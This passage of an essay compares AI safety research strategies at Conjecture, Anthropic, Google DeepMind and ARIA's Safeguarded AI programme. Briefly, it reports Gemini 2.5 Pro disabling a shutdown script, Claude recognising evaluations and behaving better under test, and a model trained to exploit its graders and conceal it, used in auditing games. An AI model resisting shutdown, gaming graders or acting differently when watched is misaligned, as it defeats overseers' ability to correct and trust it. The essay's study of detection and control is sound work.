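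In one of the quick projects, Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture tried using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. They published a preliminary report, and several independent researchers took up the idea. Anthropic and Google DeepMind later used the method on much larger models. This is the closest Conjecture has come to a major success, but by the time the method's value became clear, the company had moved on to something else and Sharkey had left.

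### Refine

Conjecture's most deliberate attempt at variety was Refine, an incubator for people with new ideas about alignment. Shimi, who ran it, explained why in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He did not expect any existing approach to solve the whole problem, and he thought difficult discoveries usually come from evidence that many different approaches turn up, and seldom from one genius. His reasoning is nearly the opposite of the argument for building an organisation around one person's vision.

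Shimi wanted more "conceptual" researchers, who work on how to understand the problem, because he thought most new approaches came from them. He saw three obstacles. Newcomers usually learned from an established researcher and absorbed that person's assumptions. Many people wrongly believed that they first had to master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. And those who started on their own got almost no feedback. Other training programmes, such as SERI MATS, mostly taught people to work on existing agendas.

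Refine ran from August to October 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The plan was to begin with two weeks of reading and discussion on how science makes progress and why alignment is difficult. For the other ten weeks, each participant would repeat a short cycle:

1. They came up with an idea and explored it.
2. They discussed its assumptions, its useful parts and its limits with Shimi.
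3. If the idea seemed irrelevant or impossible to improve, they wrote up what they had learned and started on another. Otherwise they pursued the questions that the discussion had raised.

The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They received a stipend, travel and housing. Five established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, agreed to read some of the work and say whether it excited them.

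Shimi had hoped the participants would develop agendas radically different from anything in the field. He scored the programme zero out of five by that measure in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not very different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together the five had published about 25 posts. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

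Shimi blamed the failure partly on his recruiting. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in AI safety already used, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have started with a survey of existing research and with exercises in finding holes in people's theories of alignment. Instead, he and the participants had mostly discussed two of his own frameworks and the ideas they came up with, even though the programme was designed to free newcomers from a mentor's assumptions.

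He decided not to run a second cohort. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, SERI MATS was training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and he thought his own research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi thought that might be sensible if there were decades left, but he expected much less time and already had a plan.

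### Whether three months could test an agenda

Three months was probably enough to reject some ideas, since a good critic may notice in an afternoon that a proposal depends on a false assumption. But an idea that survived ten weeks of discussion would still have been almost entirely untested. Participants were not expected to build anything or run large experiments, and the success criterion was how different an agenda was, which has little to do with whether it would work. A radically new agenda at the end of October would have needed years of further work before anyone could judge it.

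Refine was therefore mainly a very small test of a way to find new agendas. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of producing a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none about 33% of the time. If the chance were one in ten, which would still be a good return for a funder looking for hits, a cohort would produce none about 59% of the time. Shimi's score is thus only weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

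The failed incubator also took only five people three months, about as much work as a laboratory of thirty does in two weeks. Someone who believed in hits-based research would have had reason to fix the recruitment and run it several more times. Shimi had better uses for his time, but his decision not to meant that the field learned little about whether incubators can produce new agendas.

### Cognitive emulation

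The November retrospective also announced the change to one agenda. Conjecture made the change because it was short of money, not because it had found an agenda that clearly beat the others. It still thought larger portfolios of bets gave the best chance of solving alignment, but decided to focus on "a unifying agenda for the time being". Raising money from safety funders had taken much longer than expected, and the founders now wished they had started on products and approached investors earlier.

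Conjecture described the new agenda three months later in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Like MIRI, it wanted an alternative to relying on neural networks that nobody understands. It proposed building systems that reason the way people do, without copying the brain, and so are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A neural network or ordinary code could carry out a step of reasoning, as long as the result was what a person's reasoning would lead to and nothing unexplained happened in the background.

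Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding why. It accepted that a useful system would need some, but wanted to use as little as possible and record where it was. Similarly, the programming language Rust prevents memory errors by default and requires programmers to label any code in which they switch the protection off.

The aim was to keep a system's abilities within a roughly human range and to know that they would stay there. Laws, companies and other institutions work tolerably well partly because nobody they deal with is vastly more capable than a person. If an AI system had human abilities and failed in human ways, the same institutions might cope with it. Conjecture's proposed test was that these systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without much changing.

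Conjecture did not claim that such a system would share human values or be safe in the hands of a malicious user. Its developers would use it to speed up alignment research, including work on methods for systems far more capable than people. OpenAI announced a similar aim for its Superalignment team a few months later, but planned to align a powerful neural network after training it, while Conjecture wanted to build something understandable from the start. Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI was the slower one. It drew a comparison with chess programs, where Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human work and was still much weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by itself.

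Conjecture left most technical details out of the proposal because it feared that other companies would use them to build more powerful AI. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published that July, was somewhat more specific. Conjecture would divide a task into the steps a person would take, and train small models for particular steps instead of using one large model for everything. The user could read the steps, correct them and combine them into larger procedures. A system for checking invoices, for example, might use a small model to find the amounts, ordinary code to add them up, and a person to decide about anything unusual. By then the company was also presenting the approach as a way to automate office work.

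### The critics and Conjecture's reply

Many commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* asked for a concrete research path. One thought that "make humanlike systems without Magic" was a wish and not a research agenda, since anyone who knew how to do it would have already solved much of alignment. Another argued that such systems would be harder to build than ordinary AGI, because they resembled the AI that people had tried and failed to build before deep learning. Lenat's experience with Cyc, which also depended on skilled people spelling out human reasoning, supports this objection.

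A reader who would have liked the project seven years earlier thought it now needed "huge miracles" to finish in time. If another company's system became good enough to help with alignment first, cognitive emulation might not have time to catch up before someone built a dangerous system.

The readers also disagreed about whether a small company should make this kind of bet. One had sharply lowered their expectations of Conjecture, because its earlier interpretability work had produced pieces that other researchers could use, whereas cognitive emulation would be worth something only if it succeeded spectacularly. Another reader liked the bet for that reason. They argued that nobody knew how to solve alignment, so a proposal that was really different and not obviously bad deserved a try, and that most people avoid research that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal.

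In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought that all its public research would amount to less than a single workshop paper, and that it often stated conclusions more confidently than the evidence allowed. They also thought it had hired too quickly. A start-up normally stays small until it knows what to build, and they expected Conjecture to change direction again, which is harder with a large staff. They worried that investors would push it to put products ahead of safety. Citing sources they could not name, they also accused it of describing itself differently to investors and to people in AI safety.

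Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece" and objected that it could not answer claims about private conversations whose details were hidden. It agreed that its research output had been weak, and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It mainly complained that the critics had judged an outdated strategy and ignored its current one. The critics replied that very little information about cognitive emulation was public. Conjecture was right that its first year was a poor guide to the new agenda, but it had withheld what outsiders needed to assess that agenda. The critics had suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers, which would have partly solved the problem.

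A researcher who defended Conjecture argued that critics should not judge a laboratory looking for rare successes by its early output, because most such work is expected to fail. They thought the company had reacted well to its early failures and that its work on sparse autoencoders was already influencing others. The critics asked when to expect results, after $10 million and with a staff of twenty. Conjecture could have answered this fair question by naming an early result that cognitive emulation should produce and a deadline for it, but neither of its 2023 descriptions of the agenda did so.

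### How the single agenda ended

Conjecture lost some of its best people by concentrating on cognitive emulation. Many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change. The two researchers behind the simulator essay had already left in late 2022. They could all continue elsewhere, so the field did not lose their skills, but the company kept only the researchers willing to work on its new agenda.

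In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software", a related idea. According to Wikipedia's article *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and ControlAI's page *Connor Leahy* describes him as now focused on policy. MIRI's leaders had made the same move from research to policy three years earlier.

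Conjecture meant cognitive emulation to be a safer route to powerful AI, available before anyone built AGI by the usual methods. The large companies did not adopt it, and their strongest models are still neural networks that nobody fully understands. As with MIRI's private research, outsiders can't tell whether the idea was wrong, too large for the company or badly carried out.

Conjecture is therefore poor evidence for either policy. Its short bets mostly ended before anyone could learn whether they were sound, and its single bet lasted about three years without achieving its aim. The company was inexperienced, had little money and believed time was short during both attempts. Comparing sparse autoencoders with cognitive emulation is more informative. A few people could try sparse autoencoders on a small model within weeks and hand the results to others, so a short bet suited them. Nobody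 could have tested all of cognitive emulation that quickly, but Conjecture could have tested part of it, for instance by building one system for a difficult task and letting outsiders check whether they could predict its behaviour.

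## Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Sparse autoencoders, which Conjecture tried for a few weeks, became a major research programme at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and have well-staffed teams working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. The two teams know each other's work well and have written papers together. Yet in the spring of 2025, Google DeepMind's team was losing confidence in its main tool, while Anthropic's chief executive announced that interpretability might be close to a breakthrough.

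Developers can read every number inside a neural network without knowing what the numbers do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that for decades most people regarded networks as inscrutable "black boxes". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the stronger view that a faithful explanation of a complex system must be too complex to be useful. It replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. This is a good answer to the claim that the task is hopeless, but complete access to a network does not guarantee that a short explanation of it exists.

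### From car detectors to language models

Chris Olah was one of the first people to study networks systematically in this way, at Google and then at OpenAI. In 2020 he and his colleagues began publishing their work on "circuits" in networks that classify photographs. They found single neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and they traced the connections between them. A car neuron became active when wheel neurons detected wheels in the lower part of the object and other neurons detected other visual signs of a car.

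Olah and Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where they made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and began studying language models. Anthropic set out to discover whether researchers could turn a language model into a computer program that people can understand. The team soon found mechanisms for copying and continuing patterns. For example, if a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace once, the model can use these mechanisms to predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

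Most neurons in language models, though, had the mixed meanings that Conjecture studied with its polytopes. The team explained this by "superposition", the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. The overlap causes little confusion when only a few concepts are active at once, but anyone who looks at one neuron at a time sees several concepts mixed together.

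Amodei says that superposition held up progress for a while. The dates in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the team's publications, suggest a delay of almost two years. The team published its mathematical framework for language models in December 2021. In June 2022 it tried changing the network's design to make more neurons readable, and that September it studied superposition in toy models. It published its first sparse autoencoder, for a one-layer model, in October 2023.

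### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to describe this list, x, using a few items from a very large dictionary of "features". It has two parts:

- The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are numbers it learns and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The result is a much longer list, in which each entry gives the strength of one feature.
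- The decoder adds up the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activation.

Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation, and S(f) measures how much of the dictionary the autoencoder uses. Anthropic's early versions summed the features' strengths, while Google DeepMind's later ones counted the active features. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. If λ is 0.01 and S is a count, using one more feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activation perfectly using features that nobody could interpret.

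The autoencoder finds features without being given a list of concepts to look for. Researchers then work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having an AI model do so. According to Amodei, one of Anthropic's features represented musical genres that express discontent. In 2024 the team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found over 30 million features. When researchers artificially strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

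The loss does not measure whether these are the features the model uses, or whether they are useful to anyone. Its sparsity penalty can also mislead, because penalising the number of active features controls only the average. A dictionary can therefore score well if a few features are active nearly all the time and the rest almost never. Those very frequent features are often uninterpretable.

### Google DeepMind's test

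Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, was strongly committed to this approach. In a 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether this work was proving useful. There is no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so they reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with ambitious tasks, the autoencoders should already do something useful that other methods could not easily do.

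Smith and colleagues tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open models. The standard method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They compared it with probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar kinds of request, but thought the autoencoder probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the examples.

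The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests combined with "jailbreaks", text designed to get past a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding instruction contained. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did very well on familiar requests but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extra training on conversations improved the autoencoders but closed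 only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation of each activation instead of the original. This lowered the probes' scores by less than 0.003 on familiar requests but by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.04 after the extra training. The autoencoder was therefore losing some of the information the probes needed.

The autoencoders did help to expose a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated the two original sets of requests very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this accidental difference. Removing it also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a larger study of probes on many data sets, found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*,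 the study's researchers describe repeatedly finding a promising advantage for autoencoders that disappeared when they tried harder to find a good alternative. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more believable.

Other results were mixed. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder features in detecting misuse related to biology, but autoencoders had also done poorly in studies of removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have made them change direction. They were more worried that many people had looked for tasks where autoencoders clearly beat simple methods and had found few. They decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

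They were also unsure how to interpret their test results. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could perform worse than a linear probe. Or the model may contain the right concepts but the autoencoder may have learned them badly, which better training might fix.

### Circuit tracing and Anthropic's 2027 goal

In the same month, Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes in answering a particular prompt. The team used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation between two points in the network instead of describing the activation at one point. This lets researchers see which features influence which. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines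 with the feature for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. The team also found that Claude plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

In his essay the following month, Amodei took these results as a sign that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years there would be something like an MRI scan for AI, a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. But he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

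His evidence fell far short of that goal. The team had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected a single model to contain millions. He also cited an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a problem in a model and several other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei also has an incentive to sound hopeful, because Anthropic, he said, would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

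The two companies disagreed about whether further work on the same agenda would overcome the tool's known flaws, not about what those flaws were. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out many of them, and its co-authors included Nanda and three people from Anthropic.

### The pragmatic strategy

Nanda told Wiblin, a podcast host, in July 2025 that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models completely. He said that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, might be enough if developers combined it with other safety methods. That December his team made this its official strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its work by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on current models that resemble the real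 problem. It said researchers should try the simplest methods first. Those exploring without a definite task should aim to see signs of progress within two weeks, and should eventually find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

Google DeepMind's team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately autoencoders reproduced activations with a given number of features, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. In the first six months after Anthropic published its method, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. It learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

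Google DeepMind's favourite example of the new approach was work by Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that did not. They subtracted the difference from the activations while the model was working, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Despite all the work on sparse autoencoders, this much simpler method did best. Google DeepMind notes that the subtraction could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

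In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded, without needing to look inside the network, that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Google DeepMind considers the objection that the greatest discoveries come from open-ended exploration, so short deadlines sacrifice the rare, very large successes. It replies that this "might be true", that its own staff disagree, and that part of the field should do open-ended exploration. But it thinks curiosity already attracts more researchers to basic science than the value of that work justifies. It also says that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great, which bears on every argument for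 commitment.

One commenter answered that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. The warning is fair, but it has the same survivorship problem as Hinton's story. Lindsey takes a middle position. He finds practical tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help along the way. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal before revealing a pattern of activity linked to the model's usual character. Google DeepMind accepts that his team has reason to work this way, because it has early access to new models and unusually good research taste.

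A few days later, Gao (2025) defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really happening, and that researchers were finding simpler and more accurate circuits. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argued that both sides had noticed something important and missed something else.

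### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic released its most practical new tool in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model turns an activation, h, into a written explanation, and another copy uses only that explanation to estimate the activation as ĥ. Training rewards the pair for reducing the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Subhash Kantamneni had earlier worked on the negative study of autoencoder probes, so at least one critic of sparse autoencoders kept working on interpretability.

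The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations. The loss does not require the explanations to be true or even readable. The team keeps them readable by first training the models to summarise text and then penalising them for drifting too far from that style.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

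Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that Claude knew it was being tested but didn't say so. These signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, but the signs generally became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic, as they should if the method works.

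A more demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover this motive from the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool, against less than 3% with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. In an earlier version of the trial, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents used to train the motive into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way to search those documents.

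A 13% success rate may be more useful than it seems, because ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once if the attempts were independent. But an auditor investigating a real model would also have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

The explanations often contain invented details, so researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. Producing an explanation for every word of a long conversation also takes too much compute. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the method fails by either standard, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation and because the explanation may be false. The first problem is serious for people who want to understand mechanisms, since the translator is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands.

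In July the team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which identifies a "workspace", a small part of Claude's internal activity that Claude can report on and reason with. The researchers found it by measuring how activity in each layer affects, on average, the words the model might say later. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French but could still continue it in Spanish. According to Anthropic's *Global workspace*, a model prevented from using the workspace still talked normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

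Nanda heads the team that gave up on complete reverse-engineering, but he accepts this major finding about how models work from the team that kept studying their internals. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses invited by Anthropic, he reports replicating the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open model. He expects the technique to be useful but limited in audits.

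### What the tests can and cannot settle

The harmful-intent task was a good test of sparse autoencoders as detectors, but a poor test of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Researchers had thousands of labelled examples to train a linear probe on, whereas the main safety argument for interpretability concerns problems that nobody has thought to label, such as a hidden goal. Like a sparse autoencoder, a linear probe uses the network's internal activations. Its near-perfect score shows that these contain information about harmful intent in a simple form, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to understand models.

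The game with the hidden motive comes closer to the agenda's purpose. Sparse autoencoders did badly there too unless they were given the relevant documents, which supports Google DeepMind's lower opinion of them, but a newer tool from the same agenda did better. In Lakatos's terms, sparse autoencoders were part of the protective belt, and the hard core was the belief that people can find understandable structure inside these networks. By that standard, Anthropic's programme still looks progressive, since its newer tools have led to discoveries the older ones had not.

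However, Anthropic's aim has changed along with its tools. In 2021 it hoped to turn a model into a readable program. Anthropic now writes on its team page that its early work mapped internal mechanisms and that it increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. This is fairly close to Google DeepMind's strategy, although only Google DeepMind described the change as giving something up. It is hard to show that a research agenda has failed if its researchers can replace a difficult aim with an easier one.

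Google DeepMind has clearer grounds for stopping. It lowers a method's priority if simple alternatives keep beating it on tasks that matter, and researchers must deliberately decide to continue an exploration after a couple of weeks. They can still abandon one approach and try another on the same problem, much as Anthropic did when it moved from redesigning neurons to sparse autoencoders. These rules would therefore not necessarily have ended the work on superposition, which took almost two years to produce a good method. The greater danger is that no current task resembles the real problem well enough, so a team drops a method that would have worked on future models.

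Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so researchers can't directly measure whether they detect most of them. Instead, they have to plant problems and count how many they find. A success rate of 12–15% is far from reliable detection, but it comes from a single difficult game. The goal has a date, but Amodei did not say what share would count as success or what the company would do if it missed the goal.

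### A committed team in a company with several agendas

Anthropic's interpretability team has worked on the same broad problem since 2021, through long periods when it lacked a good method. It still works on sparse autoencoders. In May's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour. In June's, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called autoencoders a valuable tool. The team's persistence is probably the best example in AI safety of the patience that advocates of commitment want.

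Anthropic did not bet its safety work on its interpretability team. Its research pages list 35 posts on interpretability, 50 from the alignment team, 38 from a team that looks for dangerous capabilities and 30 on AI's effects on society. Post counts are a crude measure of effort, but they show that the company had other safety research to rely on if interpretability failed. Bell Labs similarly supported its semiconductor group alongside other research.

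The other work also made the interpretability team more useful. Unlike an independent laboratory committed only to interpretability, the team could study its colleagues' new models before anyone outside the company could, and it had real problems to solve in the alignment audits.

Google DeepMind's researchers benefited differently from being in a large organisation. They could lower the priority of the tool they had spent 2024 on and apply their skills to other safety problems without first finding a new employer or persuading funders to pay for a new agenda. Three weeks after announcing the new strategy, they released Gemma Scope 2, a second collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools, for other researchers.

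## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the British government's version of ARPA, and its programme directors have much the same role as DARPA program managers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the closest trial of the ARPA model in AI safety. In the autumn of 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award that it had planned as a central part of the programme.

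The Next Web (2024) called Safeguarded AI the "brainchild" of its first director, David Dalrymple, known as "davidad". He had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as an engineer at Twitter. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, he has spent five years developing a vision of how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable.

### The gatekeeper design

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, started from the weakness of existing safety tests. Developers put many questions to a model, or ask skilled people to make it misbehave, and release it if they find nothing seriously wrong. These tests can prove that a problem exists, but passing them is only weak evidence of how the model would answer questions nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation.

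He did not plan to prove that a powerful AI system was itself safe. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared such a system to uranium, which engineers keep in a containment vessel while they use the energy it produces. The contained AI would produce smaller, specialised systems, each with a proof that it was safe to use. The process had four main steps:

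1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the new system will operate. People review every change to it.
2. They write a safety specification, which defines harm and sets a limit on how likely the system may be to cause it.
3. A powerful AI trains the new system and searches for a proof that it meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.
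4. A simple program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, people decide whether to deploy the system. If not, the AI tries again.

Dalrymple called the whole safeguard a "gatekeeper". It relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one may need an extremely capable AI, but the checker can be small enough for people to verify by hand. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a false proof would fail the check.

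One of his sample specifications can be written as:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The comparison keeps everything else the same, including the weather, so a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the AI.

### Balancing a power grid

Dalrymple suggested electricity grids as an early application. Supply has to match demand at every moment, which becomes harder as grids rely more on wind and solar power. Suppose an AI system has to schedule electricity for the next half hour and the only danger is a shortage.

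- **World model:** Demand will be between 30 and 34 gigawatts (GW), and wind farms will supply between 6 and 10 GW. The chance that either falls outside its range is at most 1 in 20,000. The model makes no claim about where in the ranges they will be.
- **Specification:** The chance that the system causes a power cut must be below 1 in 10,000.
- **Solution:** The system schedules 25 GW from power stations and keeps 3 GW of batteries ready.
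- **Proof:** In the worst case the model allows, demand is 34 GW and wind supplies 6 GW. The other 28 GW is exactly what the power stations and batteries can provide. A shortage is therefore possible only if demand or wind leaves its range, and the chance of that is within the limit.

If the system had scheduled only 24 GW from power stations, the grid would have been 1 GW short in the worst case. The checker would have rejected the plan and could have returned that case as a counterexample for the AI to learn from. A real proof would also have to cover overloaded lines, broken generators and much else.

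Proving that a system will be safe for months ahead may be too difficult, so Dalrymple also described a version with a backup controller. Before each action, the checker confirms that this simpler controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, because the previous check already showed that it can make the grid safe from there.

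Dalrymple hoped to outperform existing methods in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He also had the much larger aim of persuading governments and companies around the world to use superhuman AI only behind safeguards of this kind. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they could have reason to agree if the approach reduced the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years and earned more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

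He divided the programme into three parts, each meant to refute a sceptical claim. The first would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, because sceptics said nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. The second would develop the machine learning, to answer the claim that training a provably safe system would cost too much to be competitive. The third would use such a system in practice, because sceptics expected companies to choose ordinary AI anyway. Conjecture never named early tests as clear as these for cognitive emulation.

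### Objections to the world model

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the method therefore only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers worked directly on identifying the specific threats that concern them.

Andrew Dickson makes a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that it would be hard to give software accurate enough data about the state of the world. He notes that engineers working on the Perseverance Mars lander guaranteed that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land safely. In the grid example, a fault in a widely used component might disconnect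 half the wind farms at once. If the model didn't include that possibility, there would be a blackout even though the proof was valid.

Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with a large group of researchers, likewise requires a model to cover the effects relevant to safety and err on the side of caution, but not to be complete. Ammann added that a monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to the backup if they don't match. She argued that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

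These are good replies for a power grid, but greater caution requires more supply. If the modellers widened the ranges to 28–36 GW for demand and 4–12 GW for wind, the system would need 32 GW from other sources instead of 28 GW. With wide enough ranges, no affordable plan would pass. People can also allow only for uncertainties they have thought of, and a backup helps only if it has time to act.

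The replies are less convincing for, for example, an AI system that advises a government, because its effects depend on what people believe and decide, which nobody can model precisely enough to prove much. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood and could in principle predict, and he wanted to deploy only specialised systems in those settings. But a company could still release a general-purpose system with no gatekeeper, so his larger aim required international agreement.

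### Cancelling the £18 million award

Dalrymple planned to give the machine-learning work to a single organisation. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a British non-profit that would work in a secure facility from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants could submit up to 50 pages, most of them about how they would run the organisation, and had to find at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

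ARIA also asked applicants to predict how much their results would improve through their own work and how much through general progress in AI. The competition ended because of Dalrymple's own answer to this question. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team would add much less.

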